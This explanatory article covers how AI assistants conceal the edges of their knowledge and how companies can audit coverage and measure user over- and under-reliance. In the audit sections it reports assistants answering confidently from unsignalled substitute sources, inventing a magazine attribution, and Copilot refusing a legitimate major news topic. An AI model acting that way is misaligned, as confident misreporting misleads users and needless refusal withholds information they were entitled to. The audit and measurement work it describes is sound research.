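# How conversational assistants hide the limits of their coverage, and how to make those limits visible

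## Why gaps show in a reference book but not in a conversation

A conversational assistant is a computer program that takes requests and replies in ordinary language, by text or voice. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. Companies use assistants to answer customers' questions, search documents and do small jobs such as changing a booking. An assistant's *coverage* is the set of questions and tasks it can handle correctly with the knowledge, sources and tools it has. Its *limit of coverage* is the point past which it no longer answers or acts reliably, even if it keeps replying.

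A printed reference work usually covers far less than an assistant does, but its readers tend to notice when they reach the limit of its coverage. An assistant's users can pass that limit without noticing, because the replies look alike whether or not the assistant covers the topic.

### One question in three places

Suppose someone wants to know who built the organ in a small village church. She first looks up the village in the index of a printed guide to the county's churches and finds no entry. Within a minute, she has learned that the guide has nothing on this church, or at least nothing under that name (the village may be listed under its parish or an older spelling). She knows that she still has no information about the organ.

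A search engine gives her results for a church with the same dedication in another county, a family-history forum and a firm that repairs organs. She can see from the titles and addresses that none of these is what she asked for. An empty results page would show the gap more clearly, but an engine that searches the whole web rarely returns one.

The chat assistant gives her a sentence naming a builder and a year. The name may be right. It may have appeared in the model's training data, or the assistant may have found it through *retrieval*, which means looking up documents and giving them to the model before it answers. The name may also be a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement that the assistant presents as fact. Either way, the sentence reads like one about the organ of Notre-Dame. The assistant could decline to answer, but deployed assistants seldom do. If the reply links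 to a source, she can open it and judge it, much as she did with the search results. If not, she can't tell whether the assistant had any basis for the name.

### Red links and search notices

Wikipedia shows readers where articles are missing. An editor can link a phrase to an article that nobody has written yet, and the software shows that link in red. Spinellis and Louridas (2008), in *The Collaborative Organization of Knowledge*, used the English edition's editing history up to February 2006, about 28.2 million revisions, to study what became of these links. For every complete article, they counted about 1.8 that were either missing or "stubs", the site's label for entries that need expanding. The ratio held steady from 2003 to 2006 while the encyclopedia grew from 140,000 articles to 1.4 million. Most articles appeared in the same month as the first link to them, and in about 97% of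 cases different people made the link and wrote the article.

Spinellis and Louridas take this as evidence that red links prompt people to write. The timing alone doesn't prove it, since a topic in the news will attract links and an article at once. But the links and the articles came from different people, which suggests that a gap can help the people who maintain a reference work as well as its readers.

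Even a visible gap needs explaining. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2014), Wikipedia's community newspaper, complained that red links had become scarce, partly because people had come to think they were bad, although the site's guideline encourages them. In *Help editors understand why red links exist*, the editor Whatamidoing asked Wikipedia's developers to add a short explanation to the editing screen because newcomers might mistake the links for errors.

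Search engines have the opposite difficulty because they nearly always have something to list. In April 2020 Google began showing US users a message when nothing it found matched a search particularly well. The company's announcement, *Getting to great matches in Google Search* (Tucker, 2020), called the message a signal that "we probably haven't found what you're looking for". In 2021 Google added a notice for topics on which the results were changing quickly, and in August 2022 it added another for searches where its systems had little confidence in the overall quality of the results. The 2022 announcement used the term "data void" for a subject on which reliable information is scarce or has yet to appear.

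These notices turned out to be rare. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries on Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. They took the queries from social-media posts that urge people to look something up, which earlier work had linked to poor results. Even so, only about 1% of the queries drew any notice, and nearly all of those notices were the one about poor matches. The notice about quality appeared for 301 queries in the first round and for none in the third, though many of the same searches still led to unreliable sites. It was inconsistent even before it disappeared: when the researchers repeated the 301 searches about every four and a half hours, an average of 3.2% of the queries that had the notice in one repetition had lost it by the next.

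Robertson and colleagues also trained a model to recognise low-quality data voids from the query and its results, and it found 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. The model was trained on Google's own notices, so this estimate calls for some caution, but a cruder count based on quality ratings of the listed sites fell in the same range. Williams (2025) reports in *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners* that Google did not announce the withdrawal of the notices. Google's help page *Reliable results on Search* still described them in April 2026.

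So a search page can hide a gap too. An entry is visibly missing from an index even if nobody has thought about the omission, but a search page shows a notice only if a detector finds the gap. When the detector fails, the page looks the same as it would for a well-covered subject. An assistant that is supposed to admit its limits has the same problem.

### What a book hides

Reference books can hide gaps too. A two-page article on a village church may leave out the organ without any sign of the omission. Wikipedia marks its gaps inconsistently. Spinellis and Louridas note that some pages need more work but carry no stub label, and they cite the criticism that its coverage follows the interests of young, technically minded contributors. A red link exists only where somebody added one. An index is also little help to a reader who doesn't know the right word, while an assistant lets her describe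 what she is looking for.

All of this is true, so the claim has to be narrower. A static reference shows when an entry is missing but mostly hides gaps within an entry. Even then, a book and an assistant fail differently. A reader who finishes the article without finding the organ mentioned has no answer, while a user who asks an assistant about the organ gets one, and if it is wrong, she is worse off than before she asked. Books also print false statements, but every reader sees the same sentence, so a reviewer can find it and have the publisher correct it.

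### Three kinds of limit

The church organ example is a case of missing information. An assistant can also fall short in other ways, and what the user should do next depends on the kind of failure.

The assistant on a railway company's website is meant to deal with trains and tickets. This is its *declared scope*, the requests its maker has decided it should serve. A passenger who asks it for a lasagne recipe has made an *out-of-scope request*, one that falls outside the declared scope. The underlying model could probably write a decent recipe, so this limit is a matter of policy, and the passenger should ask elsewhere.

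Another passenger asks whether tomorrow's strike will stop the 8.15 train. The question is well within the assistant's scope, but if the model's training ended months ago and the company's documents don't mention the strike, the assistant has no information about it. Here the limit is what the assistant knows or can look up, so the passenger might find the answer on a news site or by asking again later.

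A third passenger wants a refund. The assistant may explain the refund rules perfectly but have no connection to the payments system, which is a limit on what it can do. Falsely telling the passenger that the refund is on its way does harm, because the passenger then stops asking for it.

An *unanswerable question* has no correct direct answer, because it is underspecified, rests on a false premise, or asks what nobody knows. In its 2022 announcement, Google described a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, which had produced a highlighted box with the date of Lincoln's assassination. The date was accurate, but the box was still a bad reply, and more documents would not have helped because the fault was in the question.

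### Habitable languages

Designers met the problem of invisible limits long before language models. By the mid-1960s, researchers could write grammars that let a computer analyse some English sentences, but far from all. Such a system needs what Watt (1968), in *Habitability*, called a habitable language, one in which users can express themselves without straying into sentences it does not allow.

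Three years earlier Watt, in *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars*, had explained the difficulty with the example of an American archaeologist who meets a French colleague who speaks a little English. The American tries a few simple sentences, finds that they are understood, and assumes that similar ones will be too. Eventually he uses one that the Frenchman doesn't understand. The Frenchman has less trouble staying within their shared English, because he usually knows when he is making something up. The computer's user is in the American's position. If "Is a neuron here?" works, the user expects "Are there any neurons here?" to work too, and nothing in either sentence shows that the grammar covers only the first. Watt proposed widening the grammar to cover the most likely guesses of this kind. He called his thesis highly plausible but admitted that he knew of no experiment that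 tested it.

Some later evidence came from systems that answered typed questions from a database. Harry Tennant evaluated one of them, PLANES, in 1980, and *Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding* (1983), by Tennant, Ross and colleagues, describes the discouraging results. After PLANES failed on one sentence, users inferred that it would fail on many others. They then limited themselves to such a narrow range of sentences that they could not solve many of the problems they were given, although the system could handle every problem in the evaluation. They also did not adapt successfully with practice.

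*Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) drew on that evaluation and others to distinguish linguistic coverage, the wordings a system can analyse, from conceptual coverage, the things it has data about. A question could be rejected for lack of either, and users often guessed the wrong one. Some kept rewording questions about salaries for a system that held no salary data. Others gave up on questions that the system could have answered after a small change of wording. One system, Masque, could handle "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering". The missing index entry is ambiguous in the same way, since the village may be absent from the book or listed under another name.

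Forms and menus mostly avoid this, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues observed, because the user can read the possible questions off the screen. Tennant and colleagues at Texas Instruments had built the same idea into a language interface called NLMenu, in which the user composed a sentence by picking words and phrases from menus. After each choice, the system offered only words that could legally come next, so nobody could enter a sentence it was unable to process. In pilot studies, every subject solved every problem. But users can ask only what somebody has written into the grammar, sometimes in a phrasing they wouldn't have chosen. *Self-service Ad-hoc Querying Using Controlled Natural Language* (Barzdins, Grasmanis and colleagues, 2016) describes a looser version for hospital records, a restricted English with a fixed vocabulary. Most of the medical students in the study could write queries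 in it after a two-hour lecture.

Voice assistants brought the problem to a much larger public. *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (Moore, 2016) describes a "habitability gap" in systems such as Apple's Siri. Speech systems become easier to use as they become more flexible, until users no longer know what they can say and usability collapses. Moore illustrates this with a curve, credited to Mike Phillips, that does not plot actual measurements. Moore advised matching the whole design to its weakest component, which would mean giving an assistant with limited understanding a robotic voice, but most makers have chosen humanlike voices instead.

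### What language models changed

Language models have closed most of the linguistic gap, so either wording of the Baltic question now works. The conceptual gap remains, because a database does not gain salary figures when its interface can process the word "salary". Users no longer get the rejection message, which was ambiguous but at least showed them that something lay outside the system. PLANES would have failed on a question about missing data, but a language model writes a reply.

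*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) considers systems that turn a manager's question into a database query. If the query adds up the wrong column, the answer has the same format and confident phrasing as a correct one, and the figure is usually of a plausible size. Wu imagines a system that is right 85% of the time but cannot indicate which answers are correct. A manager who wants to catch the 15 wrong answers in 100 has to check all 100.

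Wu also argues that a generative component has no way to signal failure that a caller can distinguish from an answer. That seems too strong for conversation, where a model can write "I don't know" and sometimes does. A weaker version of the claim holds up, because the same process produces both the admissions and the answers. An admission can therefore be mistaken, and the lack of one doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

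Halupedia, a website launched in 2026, takes the change to its extreme. It looks like Wikipedia, but Futurism reported that a model invents each article when a reader searches for a term or clicks a link. The site is fictitious by design. Because every link produces an article, it has no equivalent of the red links that mark missing articles on Wikipedia.

Older systems revealed their gaps by accident, but the makers of an ordinary assistant have to signal them deliberately. The basic way to do this is *abstention*, which means withholding a direct answer because of a limit of knowledge, sources or scope. Too much abstention is *over-refusal*, where the assistant withholds answers it could have given correctly, while too little encourages *over-reliance*, where users act on its wrong answers.

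A system can decide when to abstain by using a *confidence signal*, any measurement from a model that helps estimate whether its answer is right. How far to trust the signal depends on its *calibration*, which is how closely stated or measured confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If the signal is well calibrated, about 80 of 100 answers given at 80% confidence will be correct. Wu prefers *structural abstention*, a design in which the system cannot represent questions outside a fixed set, so it declines them without estimating confidence. NLMenu was similar in 1983, except that its users could not enter such questions at all.

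## Finding where an assistant's coverage ends

Even the maker of an assistant has no list of what it covers. The company knows which documents the assistant can search, but nobody can read through all of a model's training data, and the assistant may still get a fact wrong when the data includes it. The practical way to find the limit is to audit the assistant by asking questions whose answers the testers already know and recording where the replies go wrong. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and university researchers have audited public chatbots this way, and a company can do the same with its own assistant.

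### Where to look

Failures cluster, so an auditor can save effort by starting with the kinds of question that usually cause them.

Recent events are one place where an assistant's coverage can end. A model's training stops at some date, after which it depends on retrieval, which may return an old page. In late May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, journalists asked four assistants "Who is the Pope?" for a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave replies naming Francis, and Copilot's included the date of his death (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

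Such a gap can close quickly once someone publishes the missing information. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested several models on false claims that were circulating online. Some models got a fake Ryanair picture and a miscaptioned Green Party video wrong, but all of these answered correctly after Full Fact published its checks.

Rare facts, such as who built the village organ, appear in few documents or none. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that chatbots most often failed to retrieve anything useful when asked about a very local detail. In Hindi, these details were often village incidents, local administration, or remarks by people whom the English-language press rarely mentions. Language is a separate problem, because search engines can serve a language poorly even when it has hundreds of millions of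 speakers.

Errors about local rules are hard to notice because the answer may be true somewhere else. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot benchmark, the charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave one nation's rules as if they applied to the whole United Kingdom. The chatbots did better on some of the more sensitive civic questions, where none repeated the central piece of misinformation. In the EBU study, Perplexity told Czech Radio's testers that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it.

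An assistant covers private data, such as a passenger's booking or a company's internal price list, only if somebody has connected it to the right records. The public audits leave out private data because outside testers have no records to check the replies against, so a company has to write this part of the test itself.

The last of the usual places to find a gap in coverage is a question with a false premise. The consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", when the allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, was £20,000. Both gave advice without correcting the figure. A model might state the allowance correctly when asked directly and still miss the error here, so testing the fact alone won't find the problem.

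### Collecting the questions

The best questions are ones that users have asked, in their own words. For the EBU study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries used a common set of 30 questions drawn from their audiences' searches, such as "Is climate change getting better?" The organisers chose the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. This gave the assistants a fair chance of finding an answer, but it also removed the questions they were least likely to cover. An auditor looking for where coverage ends should include those questions.

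A company can use its assistant's conversation log to find where coverage ends, but the log has its own bias. People may stop asking certain kinds of question after one failure, as users of PLANES did, so a topic that rarely appears in the log may be one they have given up on.

Test questions can also come from the documents themselves. The Open Data Institute (ODI) generated more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the British government's website and used them to test 11 models. This method covers public rules with little effort and supplies an answer key, but it produces only questions that some page answers. The auditor has to add questions that no page answers, perhaps from public test sets such as AA-Omniscience, which covers factual recall, and AbstentionBench, which collects questions a model should decline.

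The next step is to sort the questions by category and test a similar number from each. Taking them in proportion to traffic doesn't work for rare categories. If 2% of an assistant's questions are in Hindi, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten, and ten questions can't distinguish a good category from a bad one. For a share of right answers *p* measured on *n* questions, the margin of error is roughly

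2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the true score is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points for ten questions, 8 points for 100 and 4 points for 400. This assumes the questions are independent. Three wordings of the same question give less information than three different questions, because an assistant that lacks the fact will probably fail on all three wordings.

### Running and grading the test

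An auditor should test the product that people use. Full Fact tested false claims through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and OpenAI objected that this was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, and it also applies to Suzgun and colleagues, who used APIs but left web search switched on. The EBU study used the free consumer versions. The auditor should also ask each question more than once, because a single good answer may be luck. Full Fact asked its questions daily and found a handful of cases in which a model's answers were clearly inconsistent.

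Grading takes the most work. EBU's journalists reported that checking one reply thoroughly could take several hours, largely because they had to trace claims to sources that didn't contain them. Before seeing any replies, the auditor should write down the accepted answer and the date on which it holds. Other language models can do some of the grading if they are given that answer. When Suzgun and colleagues had three models grade 850 free-text answers as right or wrong, all three agreed on 805. The three models they used to explain why answers were wrong all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. An automated grader may therefore be good enough for scoring, but a person should check any diagnosis that will decide what to fix.

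Answer keys contain mistakes too. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The usual figure is 4,096 km, about 45 miles more, which matched a different option in the test. Suzgun and colleagues treated the article's figure as correct, so a model that chose the better figure would have been marked wrong.

The auditor records whether each reply was right, wrong or declined. A separate column shows whether the assistant answered from a *substitute source*, one that covers the same topic as the source the question called for but differs in place, date, scope or detail. The column is separate because an answer from a substitute can happen to be right. The auditor also counts declined replies separately from wrong ones, because a combined total would not distinguish users who knew they had no answer from users who believed a false one.

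The reason an assistant declines to answer also matters. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits, although the case was one of the biggest stories in Norway and NRK had covered it at length. The EBU report suggests that the subject of abuse had triggered a safety filter. If so, an auditor who marked the refusal as a gap in knowledge would send the maker looking for missing documents instead of checking the filter.

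### Hindi questions and English sources

The audit by Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford shows substitution most clearly. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected each day's articles from six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The regional services employ local journalists and do not just translate an English feed. Each day, a model turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a specific detail such as a figure or a place, for a total of 2,100 questions. Six chatbots answered all of them with web search available, giving 12,600 answers.

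The chatbots were right 88.1% of the time, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the six services, but 79.3% for Hindi, which was the worst language for every chatbot.

The models could read and write Hindi well enough, but they had trouble with retrieval. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%, but a model found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12% and answered 10%. Suzgun and James Zou, who wrote the summary, say that models answered from such substitutes with little or no indication that the source had changed. A Hindi speaker would see a fluent Hindi sentence with a figure from a real source, and couldn't detect the problem from either the language or the number.

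Across all the services, the graders attributed 38.8% of the 1,497 errors to a failure to retrieve anything relevant, 32.7% to a relevant source with different details, and only 3.3% to misreading the correct source. For Hindi, substitutes accounted for 38.5% of the errors, or about 8% of all Hindi answers. These proportions are approximate because the graders often disagreed about causes.

The cause of the Hindi gap is less certain than the gap itself. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, but it made up only 3.1% of those citations, against 2.2% for the leading Hindi news outlet. The BBC's Hindi service also publishes more stories on local news, transport and education, topics on which the models did worse in every language. Comparing stories on similar topics narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers sent all their queries from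 servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, so users in India might get better results.

An assistant can answer correctly from a different source. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, which restricts automated access to its site, and still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. A substitute source does harm when it reports something else and the reply doesn't mention the switch. An auditor can find these switches by comparing the cited page with the one the question came from. Whether the system itself can detect that its documents don't answer the question is a separate problem.

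Other evidence suggests that Hindi is not a special case. Georgia's public broadcaster, which took part in the EBU study, found that few assistants consistently used its site even when told to, and that most answers relied on English-language summaries. But which languages are weak seems to depend on the subject. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots on false news claims in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. In the Stanford audit, assistants did about as well in Russian as in French or Turkish. The two tests used different questions and different models. A general score for Russian would also hide differences between tasks, since an assistant could well be reliable on the details of a BBC Russian article and unreliable on a claim that Russian state media have spread widely.

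### What an average conceals

Hindi questions made up one sixth of the Stanford audit but produced 29% of the errors. Leaving them out would raise the overall score only from 88.1% to 89.9%. In most products, the weakest category accounts for a far smaller share of traffic. If 2% of the audit's questions had been in Hindi, the average would have been 89.6%, and nobody could have told from it that Hindi speakers got wrong answers twice as often as everyone else.

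The table shows how this might look for the railway assistant. The figures are invented, and each row stands for 100 test questions.

| Category | Share of traffic | Right | Wrong | Declined | Used a substitute source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fares and times | 90% | 95 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Today's disruption | 6% | 70 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Local railcard rules | 3% | 60 | 38 | 2 | 30 |
| Questions in Welsh | 1% | 50 | 48 | 2 | 35 |

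Weighted by traffic, the assistant is right 92% of the time. Suppose an update raises the first row to 97% and cuts the Welsh row to 20%. The average rises to 93.5%, and the company might announce an improvement, although four in five Welsh questions now go without a right answer. The average also leaves out how often the assistant declines to answer. The table shows that it declines about as rarely in Welsh as on ordinary fares, so Welsh speakers get almost no sign that they have reached a limit.

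The format of a test can also inflate an assistant's score. With web search switched off, the chatbots in the Stanford audit still answered 51 to 61% of the US and Canadian questions correctly, though the events were only hours old. Some of this came from background knowledge and some from choosing among five options, where blind guessing scores 20%. When the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options on a later day, accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without. Users don't supply a list of possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to the accuracy they would get. Models released since then may do better in both formats.

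### Questions with a false premise

Suzgun and colleagues also changed one fact in each of 100 English questions and tested four of the chatbots on them. For instance, an article about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the nine people who had died, but the altered question asked who was in the group of six survivors. One option repeated the article's description of the dead, six friends and three guides, which is nine people in all. The test also offered a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

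The four models scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, which is close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. The researchers separately checked whether each model noticed the false premise in its reasoning. Gemini did so in 80% of cases and Claude in 78%, but Grok, which had the best score, did so in only 59%. Noticing the error and choosing the right reply seem to be partly separate abilities, but four models are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

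The paper is not entirely clear about what its accuracy score measures. In places it equates a correct answer with abstaining, but elsewhere it credits Grok with finding the true facts despite the misleading question. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by recording whether the visible reply corrects the question's premise, since a correction only in the model's hidden reasoning doesn't help the user.

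The researchers call these results suggestive because they wrote the false premises to be subtle and tested only four days of English news. Nobody knows how often real users make this kind of mistake. But the same models did very well on ordinary questions, so an auditor who tested only those would have missed the weakness.

A false-premise test also needs some true premises that sound false. Without them, an assistant that disputed every premise would do well, as it would on the Stanford questions. When broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini wrongly told the Finnish and Portuguese testers that this had not happened and suggested that they might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

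### Fewer refusals

Gaps in coverage would be easier to see if assistants declined more often near their limits, but the audits suggest that they now decline very rarely. In the EBU study, the four assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The rate was 3% in an earlier round, which the BBC ran alone in December 2024. Most of that fall came from Gemini, which had accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the earlier round. Between the two rounds, the share of replies with a significant problem also fell in the BBC's own results, from 51% to 37%.

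NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a larger shift when it tested chatbots on false claims already spreading online. Each round uses ten claims and three prompts per claim, according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that got no real answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

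The headline omits the third outcome, replies that correctly refuted the claim. These must have risen from 51% to 65%, and a NewsGuard (2025) press release confirms that failures of both kinds together fell from 49% to 35%. Non-answers fell by 31 points, while correct refutations rose by 14 and false answers by 17. Whether users are better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, users are slightly worse off. They are clearly worse off on questions about medicine or law, where a mistake can do serious harm.

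According to NewsGuard, earlier chatbots either cited the date on which their data ended or refused to discuss sensitive topics. The cutoff date marked a real limit in coverage, which web search then moved. Refusing sensitive topics was a policy, so dropping it doesn't remove a warning about missing knowledge. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that answering more prompts and searching the web made the chatbots more useful and accurate in some cases but led them to spread more falsehoods in others.

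NewsGuard's figures need some caution for other reasons. The company sells data that AI developers use to keep false claims out of their models' replies, so it benefits when chatbots look unreliable. One prompt in three is a deliberate attempt at misuse, which ordinary users seldom make. Ten claims are also a small sample, and the results vary widely from month to month. NewsGuard found false claims in 28% of replies in June 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025), 20% in July (*July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025), the widely reported 35% in August, and a little over 28% by January 2026 (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rise in false answers comes from the choice of claims. Non-answers fell more steadily, from 12% in June 2025 to 5% in July and zero in August, which matches the broadcasters' findings.

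An experiment reported in August 2026 gives a more favourable picture. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots correctly refuted the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they left it entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

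Three-quarters is close to what NewsGuard's January figure implies, even though NPR left out the prompts designed for misuse. The comparison with search is new, and the chatbots did better than the search engines even though the rules favored search. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even if nobody would have clicked on it. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That objection is fair, and it applies equally to most of NewsGuard's tests.

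NPR's results also look much better than Stanford's on false premises. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots corrected the question. NPR tested newer models, but its questions were also easier in one respect, because the monastery story was known propaganda. The Stanford researchers had made up their errors that week, so no article existed to correct them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when reliable sources are scarce and dubious ones are plentiful. An audit that uses only well-known falsehoods will therefore miss chatbots' failures on false claims that nobody has written about yet.

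Some replies in the NPR test were hard to classify. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI presented the story as a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph of its reply, it added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such replies as successful. An auditor needs to decide how to grade them before starting, because a reader who stops after the first paragraph will miss the warning.

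## Testing whether users can tell what an assistant covers

An audit shows where an assistant's answers go wrong, but the harm those answers do depends on what users believe about the assistant. Welsh speakers who know that the railway's assistant is poor in Welsh can check its replies or ask at the station, but those who assume it is as good in Welsh as in English will act on wrong answers to nearly half their questions. A company therefore has to measure its users' beliefs as well as its assistant's accuracy, before and after a redesign.

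For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 users of voice assistants and found the users' expectations "dramatically out of step" with how the systems worked. Fourteen interviews can show that this gap exists, but measuring it requires a test.

### How the test works

The test reuses questions from the audit because the testers already know which of the assistant's answers are right. Each participant first reads a few questions with the assistant's real answers, laid out as users would see them. The tester then shows a new question without its answer and asks how likely the assistant is to get it right, from 0 to 100. New questions should come from every category in the audit, including those where the assistant is weak. After seeing the answer, the participant gives a second estimate and decides whether to rely on the answer or do something else, such as looking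 it up.

The estimate users make before seeing the answer shows whether they know where the assistant's coverage ends, and the one they make afterwards shows whether they can recognise a bad reply.

Participants need to have something to lose when they rely on an answer, because otherwise they have no reason to act on their doubts. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Going by the success rates alone, that chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, so the bids fell much less than the tool's value did. However, participants had to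 write the instructions themselves, and some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's.

For the railway, the tester could pay a bonus for each question the participant ends up getting right and deduct a smaller amount each time they check with staff.

The second round should use the same questions with a new group of participants, since the first group has already learned something about the assistant. The testers can reuse the stored answers if the redesign changes only how answers look, but they have to grade the answers again if it changes their content.

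Testing is also harder when the assistant is accurate. If it gets 95 answers in 100 right, a test of 100 answers contains only five wrong ones, too few to show how people treat errors. The tester can add wrong answers to the replies that participants judge, but should keep the assistant's real error rate in the examples shown at the start. The tester should also give participants no feedback while they judge, or they will learn an error rate higher than the real one.

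### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a user sees 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. She accepts 66 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance is the share of wrong answers she accepted, 24/30 or 80%. Her under-reliance is the share of right answers she rejected, 4/70 or about 6%.

She relied on 90 answers in all, too many for an assistant that is right 70 times. A redesign should do more than lower her trust. The table compares two imaginary redesigns that both bring the total down to 70.

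| Version | Right answers relied on (of 70) | Wrong answers relied on (of 30) | Total | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 66 | 24 | 90 | 80% | 6% |
| General warning | 49 | 21 | 70 | 70% | 30% |
| Warning on weak answers | 64 | 6 | 70 | 20% | 9% |

The general warning makes the user warier of every answer. She rejects three more wrong answers but also 17 more right ones, so the warning is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does nearly six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With the warning on weak answers, she rejects 18 more wrong answers and two more right ones. An overall trust score could fall by the same amount in both cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this distinction, separating the loss caused by relying too much or too little on advice from the loss caused by failing to tell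 good advice from bad.

Published rates are hard to compare because studies divide by different totals. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the user's own first answer differed from the AI's, since agreement doesn't show that the user relied on the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, under-reliance was 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and over-reliance was 1.7% of the occasions when the humans started with the right answer. That 1.7% can't be compared with the 80% above, because a railway passenger usually has no answer to start from. The study still shows that people can lose more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so a company should report both rates.

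Asking users what they think of a new version is a poor substitute for these tests. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, the strongest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. After three tasks, people who had heard the flattering description still rated their model higher than those who had heard the unflattering one, though the gap had narrowed. The quality of their work depended only on which model they had actually used. Changes in people's ratings were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but not to how well the work had turned out.

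The tasks included writing a job-application message and inventing funny acronyms. Quality in such tasks is partly a matter of taste, so ratings might follow performance more closely on factual questions. Even so, testers shouldn't tell participants which version is new.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can try an assistant on everything, so people extrapolate from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects ranging from law to arithmetic.

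For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change what people believed about the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change someone's mind and asked mostly about those, collecting 18,972 examples in all. Across random pairs, the trained model predicted a 46% chance of a change in belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people learn more from wrong answers.

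Vafa and colleagues argue that this kind of extrapolation can make a stronger model worse in use. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user of the first model soon learns that it does only arithmetic, so she asks it only arithmetic questions and gets only right answers. If she uses the second model, she may conclude from its success with hard problems that it can do any mathematics. If she then divides her questions evenly among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though this model is at least as good as the arithmetic model on every question.

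In symbols, the performance of a model *f* in use is

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all questions *x*. The term *t* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is the share of the user's questions that are *x*. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance. A user chooses them according to what she thinks the model can do, so a mistaken belief can lower the total.

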